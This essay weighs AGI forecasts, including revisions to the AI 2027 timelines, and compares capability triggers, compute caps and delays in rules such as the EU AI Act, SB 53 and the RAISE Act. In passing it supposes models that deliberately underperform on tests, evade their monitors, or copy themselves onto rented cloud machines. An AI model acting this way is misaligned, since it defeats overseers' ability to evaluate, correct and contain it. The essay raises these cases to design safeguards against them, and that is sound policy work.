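| Published | Stage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, with later medians |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
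| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027; Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029 |

The first row needs explanation because many readers took 2027 to be the group's central estimate. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that it was their single most likely year. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over several decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median could be in the 2030s.

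When forecasters publish their reasons, readers can see what changed a forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several, including faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% success, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Part of the revision therefore came from a new view of what the milestone requires, not from a change in the models.

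In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The stages would be hard to judge. A company has reached the automated-coder stage when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer what it would do. A company that had passed this stage might still keep every engineer because they added something to the AI's work.

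The group's more concrete predictions were easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later revised this estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

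This is an advantage over a vague prediction, though the forecasters graded their own predictions and the result depends on how they average the scores. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of averaging by category, raises the original mean to 75%. Different measures can also give conflicting results. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. This was the main reason they moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

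### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better definitions of AGI would not solve the real problem. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and because the explosion affected the war almost immediately. They expect AGI to have neither property.

Companies need years to turn a new capability into useful products, train people and reorganise work around it, and governments need time to change laws. Workers also move to tasks that AI can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to arrive over decades, with no jump on the day a system passes some test. They note that annual growth averaged less than 3% even during the Industrial Revolution.

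Critics of AGI as a milestone also object to definitions other than OpenAI's economic one. Researchers can't easily observe whether a system thinks like a person, and a definition based on test scores encourages companies to build systems that do well on the test without being useful. In their view, a declaration of AGI gives businesses or governments no reason to act differently.

Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) makes a narrower version of the argument. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he makes an exception to his general view of AI for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had already called for early warning systems for it in 2025.

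This argument is persuasive about employment and growth, but weaker for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. A single group with a model that can break into hardened networks could do great damage before most businesses had adopted it. A milestone can also be informative without marking a sharp change, just as distance posts along a road help a driver work out when she will arrive.

Finer milestones are especially useful when people disagree about what will follow. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 10% chance that AI progress will become three times as fast, and that this can happen only if AI first matches top human researchers. The first forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of matching them, and that the acceleration would then follow 20% of the time. The second puts these chances at 12.5% and 80%. If AI does match the researchers, the first forecaster's estimate of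 the chance of acceleration rises to 20% and the second's rises to 80%.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted this kind of question with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that progress would more than triple in speed if AI had matched top human researchers on several research tasks by 2027. Their answers could reveal disagreements about AI's effects that a forecast date for AGI would hide. With only 18 participants, though, the pilot is better evidence that the method works than of what will happen.

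### Has precision made forecasts more accurate?

Forecasts have often been inaccurate even when the question was precise. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about three. Experts forecasting results on LiveCodeBench Pro had to predict an exact percentage and were still far too cautious, at least on one set of problems.

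In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters are used to answering carefully worded questions, so their poor result suggests that understanding the subject can matter more than having a precise question.

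The AI Futures Project reports that one survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Revenue is at least as well defined as a benchmark score, so a vaguer definition can't explain why the forecasters did worse on it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* seems to cover the same survey. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups could predict a year of benchmark results fairly well and still disagree about whether those results would lead to much wider effects. More questions of the same kind would probably not show which group is right about AGI.

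Nobody seems to have directly tested whether shared definitions improve forecast accuracy. Researchers could give all forecasters the same staged milestones and show only half of them their scores as each stage resolved. If that half then predicted the later stages better, the milestones would have improved their forecasts as well as making them easier to compare. This would be fairer than giving half the group only the term "AGI" and the other half a full set of criteria, because scoring everyone by those criteria would favor the people who had seen them.

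## What can governments do with shared milestones?

A government can set an if-then rule, under which stated duties apply once a model reaches a stated capability, without knowing when that will happen. A bridge authority uses the same kind of rule when it closes the road to lorries once the wind passes 50 miles an hour, and it doesn't have to forecast the storm. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a similar advantage in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, where the rule fixes who acts and how without anyone having to predict the date.

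A public rule also has to specify who runs the test, whose result counts, and what the developer must do by when. A hypothetical rule might have a government institute check whether a model can take over a specified test network. If the model succeeds in at least three of ten runs, the developer may not release it until the institute confirms that the model's safeguards hold. If the developer ran the test instead, it could choose a weak harness, and if it only had to publish a report, it could release the model the next day.

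Existing rules usually have two triggers. One determines which developers the rule covers, and the other determines when a covered developer must take further precautions. Most public rules use computing power or company size to decide who is covered, and leave each company to decide which capabilities call for further precautions.

### What existing rules use as a trigger

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The commitments define these thresholds by risk, but a company may express them as capabilities, and most do. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds before the next summit,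 in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less computing power as subject to the same duties.

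The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each serious risk, such as cyber attack or loss of control, a company that signs the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. The company also says which safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. This is close to a general if-then rule, but each company sets its own tiers, so one company's second tier for cyber attack need not match another's.

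California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, including their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and then follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to build. But it doesn't specify how capable a model must be before this becomes a real danger. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but not for setting its thresholds very high.

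New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to use nearly the same tests of size and computing power as California. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The amended law omits the original bill's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

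The American government sets one capability threshold itself. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

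The NSA's test is classified for good reason, since developers could train on a public test and attackers could learn from it. But forecasters can't predict when a model will cross a threshold they can't see, and other governments can't easily adopt the test.

| Instrument | What brings a developer or model under it | Who sets the capability levels | What happens at a level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
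| Seoul commitments | The company signed | Each company | Adequate safeguards, or no development or release | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Each company, in the form the Code requires | The safeguards the company has listed for that tier | The Act is binding; the Code is one way to comply |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Each company | Whatever the company's framework promises | Binding |
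| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as in California | Each company | Whatever the company's framework promises | Binding from January 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | A classified level of cyber capability | The NSA | Up to 30 days' early access for the government | Voluntary for developers |

California's computing threshold may already be too high, since most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the law if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report before release, might not cover the models below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, so the state has a way to correct this.

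### Standards, an accord and a new word

OpenAI asked for common rules several times in September 2026. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wanted the rules to apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier, and to include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

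On 21 September, OpenAI proposed international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, explains that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help set them alongside industry groups from each country. The work would build on a network of AI safety institutes in ten other countries. The standards could cover how to measure the research that AI does by itself inside a company, how to classify incidents by severity, and which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review. The review requirement would be a useful if-then rule because a company could carry out the review the same day.

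OpenAI limited the consequences of a bad result. The standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", though each country could decide whether to write them into its own law. OpenAI's blueprint for an American framework has a similar gap. A post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes an assessment that CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not block their release, and that it is unclear what should happen if a model looks too dangerous to deploy. A government could therefore learn that a model had crossed a threshold but would have no power to act.

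The White House instead used a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, and possible later legislation. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

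None of these reports mentions a capability level that would bring stricter duties. If duties depend only on deadlines, a model that can help automate AI research would bring no more obligations than a much weaker one, though nobody can dispute whether a deadline has arrived. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleged a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells this kind of assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Without agreed levels, two competent auditors could approve very different precautions for equally capable models.

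On the same day, Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for all AI. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) notes that the order defines the new term by referring to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still saying "AI".

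The order makes "superintelligence" almost useless as a milestone in American law. Researchers use the word for an intellect far beyond human ability, while federal agencies must now use it for systems as ordinary as a spam filter. If Congress created a duty that applied only to "superintelligence", one court might apply it to nearly every program that makes predictions, and another might decide that no existing system qualifies. For now the damage is limited because, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by writing a test and a score into the law instead of a name.

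### A plan with delays and a limit with no number

In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside the companies. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan goes an important step further than OpenAI's September proposals by letting the government block or stop a training run if the evidence of risk is bad enough.

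David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, since Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. But the waiting period would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggest using perplexity as a shared measure and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they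 don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it is a better objection to the limits themselves. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If a person working with an AI assistant counts as more able, every better assistant would raise the limit on the next one.

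Perplexity is also an odd way to measure AI "relative to people", because it has no human reference point. People are worse than even fairly old language models at guessing the next token of a text, so by that measure AI overtook us years ago. A limit based on perplexity could still be useful, but somebody would have to decide separately which level of perplexity corresponds to which advantage over people.

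### Should capability be the trigger?

The main argument for a capability trigger is that it depends on how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous whether its developer used 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train it, and whether that developer is a large company or a start-up. The trigger also stays relevant as training becomes cheaper, and a company whose model can't do anything dangerous doesn't have to pay for precautions it doesn't need.

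Tests can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a test detects one 80% of the time, and five developers each build a model that has it. If the test's mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses the capability in at least one model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A government can reduce this risk by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level and requiring new tests after release, when users have found better ways to prompt the model. Neither measure helps much if the model deliberately underperforms on the tests.

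Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. Governments can reduce this problem with a rule that names in advance who will judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that keeps precautions in place during an appeal. Such a rule can't resolve disagreement between countries that each want their own judge.

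Another objection is that algorithms keep improving during a halt. Suppose researchers cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After a two-year halt, a company with the same data centre could train a model that would previously have needed nine times as much computing power. If the halt ended all at once, the first new model could be much more capable than any before it. This is a reason to raise a limit in small steps, with new tests at each one. A limit can still be useful, because safety research also has time to advance in those two years, especially if AI is doing some of it.

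Finally, a harmful capability may arrive before AI reaches the general level that triggers a rule. GPT-6 Astra took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network but did worse than a professional on about four in five of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. A rule that took effect only once AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work would not have covered Astra's hacking. Governments could not have relied on the OECD's indicators for a warning either, because none of the nine scales covers cyber attack.

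This objection is persuasive against using AGI or any other general level as the only trigger, but much less so against separate thresholds for cyber attack, biological weapons and automated research. However, separate thresholds miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A government could therefore use a general measure, such as a benchmark index or the amount of computing power used in training, to decide which models need thorough testing, and then use the test results for each danger to decide which precautions apply.

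### Limiting computing power instead

A cap on the computing power a developer may use for one training run requires no testing, and an inspector can check it by counting chips and metering electricity. This makes a cap particularly attractive for an international agreement, because a Chinese inspector could verify an American company's compliance without seeing its model, and the two governments wouldn't have to agree on what intelligence is. A cap also limits capabilities that nobody has thought to test for.

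The great weakness of a fixed compute cap is that it permits more capability every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as assumed before, then after two years a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. To keep capability level, the government would have to cut the cap to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, which is close to the EU's current threshold for extra duties. Many more companies could afford a run of that size, so inspectors would have more data centres to watch.

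One advantage of this gradual loosening over a halt at a capability level is that developers can use each improvement as they find it, so capability rises in smaller steps and testers can anticipate the next ones. But developers still build up spare chips under a cap, and could use them all at once if the government lifted the cap.

A cap also has to count the right computing power. A rule that covered only pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, as would a limit on pretraining loss. California's definition avoids part of this problem by also counting later training. But a developer could still get a capable system with relatively few operations by training a small model on the outputs of a much larger one.

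### Delays before release or internal use

A delay requires less of a government than either kind of limit, because the government doesn't have to decide how capable is too capable. A delay gives testers time to look for problems, and software companies time to fix the flaws a new model can find. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and its assessment of research at Anthropic took 77 days. An assessment that long would fit into Amodei's 90 days but not into the 30 days in Trump's order.

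Delaying public release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model to build a better one. Amodei's waiting period targets that internal use. It would slow a company more as AI sped up its research. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. If it had to wait 90 days before starting each one, a generation would take 270 days, and the company would advance a third more slowly. If AI cut the work to 60 days, a generation would take 150 days with the wait, and the company would advance 60% more slowly. These figures assume the company makes no progress while it waits, so the real effect would be smaller.

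A law that requires a waiting period for "much stronger" models needs a scale to measure how much stronger they are. If the law set the threshold at a five-point gain on a capability index, a company could build three models, each four points above the last, and never have to wait. Measuring each model against the last one that went through a full wait would close that loophole.

The bigger problem is that a fixed delay ends on schedule even if testers find that the model can evade its monitors. The government therefore needs the power to extend the delay and a standard for deciding when to do so. A delay works best as an automatic first step, with a capability test to determine whether the developer may go ahead.

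### Planning that needs no agreement among companies

All of these rules require companies to comply, but a government can also prepare itself. Mengesha and colleagues apply capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, to AI emergencies. The capabilities here are the government's own, and each combines an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can work out today who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency has the legal power to make the cloud provider shut the machines down. They don't need to know how likely the scenario is, or get OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on a threshold.

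Ranking risks by likelihood has failed before. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Either rule could easily exclude AI emergencies.

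Mengesha and colleagues cover a wider range of threats: concentration of power, loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. They describe scenarios using three yes-or-no features, which could include whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. Raters then judge whether a government capability applies to each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can then choose capabilities that fit its own priorities. For example, it might prefer those that help in many scenarios without doing much harm.

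In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every set of priorities. The exception was when the priority was finding capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions did so in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response.

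These numbers are very weak evidence. The researchers did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and rated each at most twice. A larger panel could easily produce a different order. The more useful idea is that a government can start with whatever ranks highly under several different priorities and make progress while people still argue about thresholds.

Officials can still use shared milestones to decide when to revise the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing the assumption that advanced AI is far away: AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or does more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first, but the second depends on figures from the companies. Neither trigger has to be very precise, because if one goes off too early, officials spend a few weeks reviewing a plan they should probably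 have reviewed anyway. By contrast, a mistaken order to stop training could cost a company billions of dollars.
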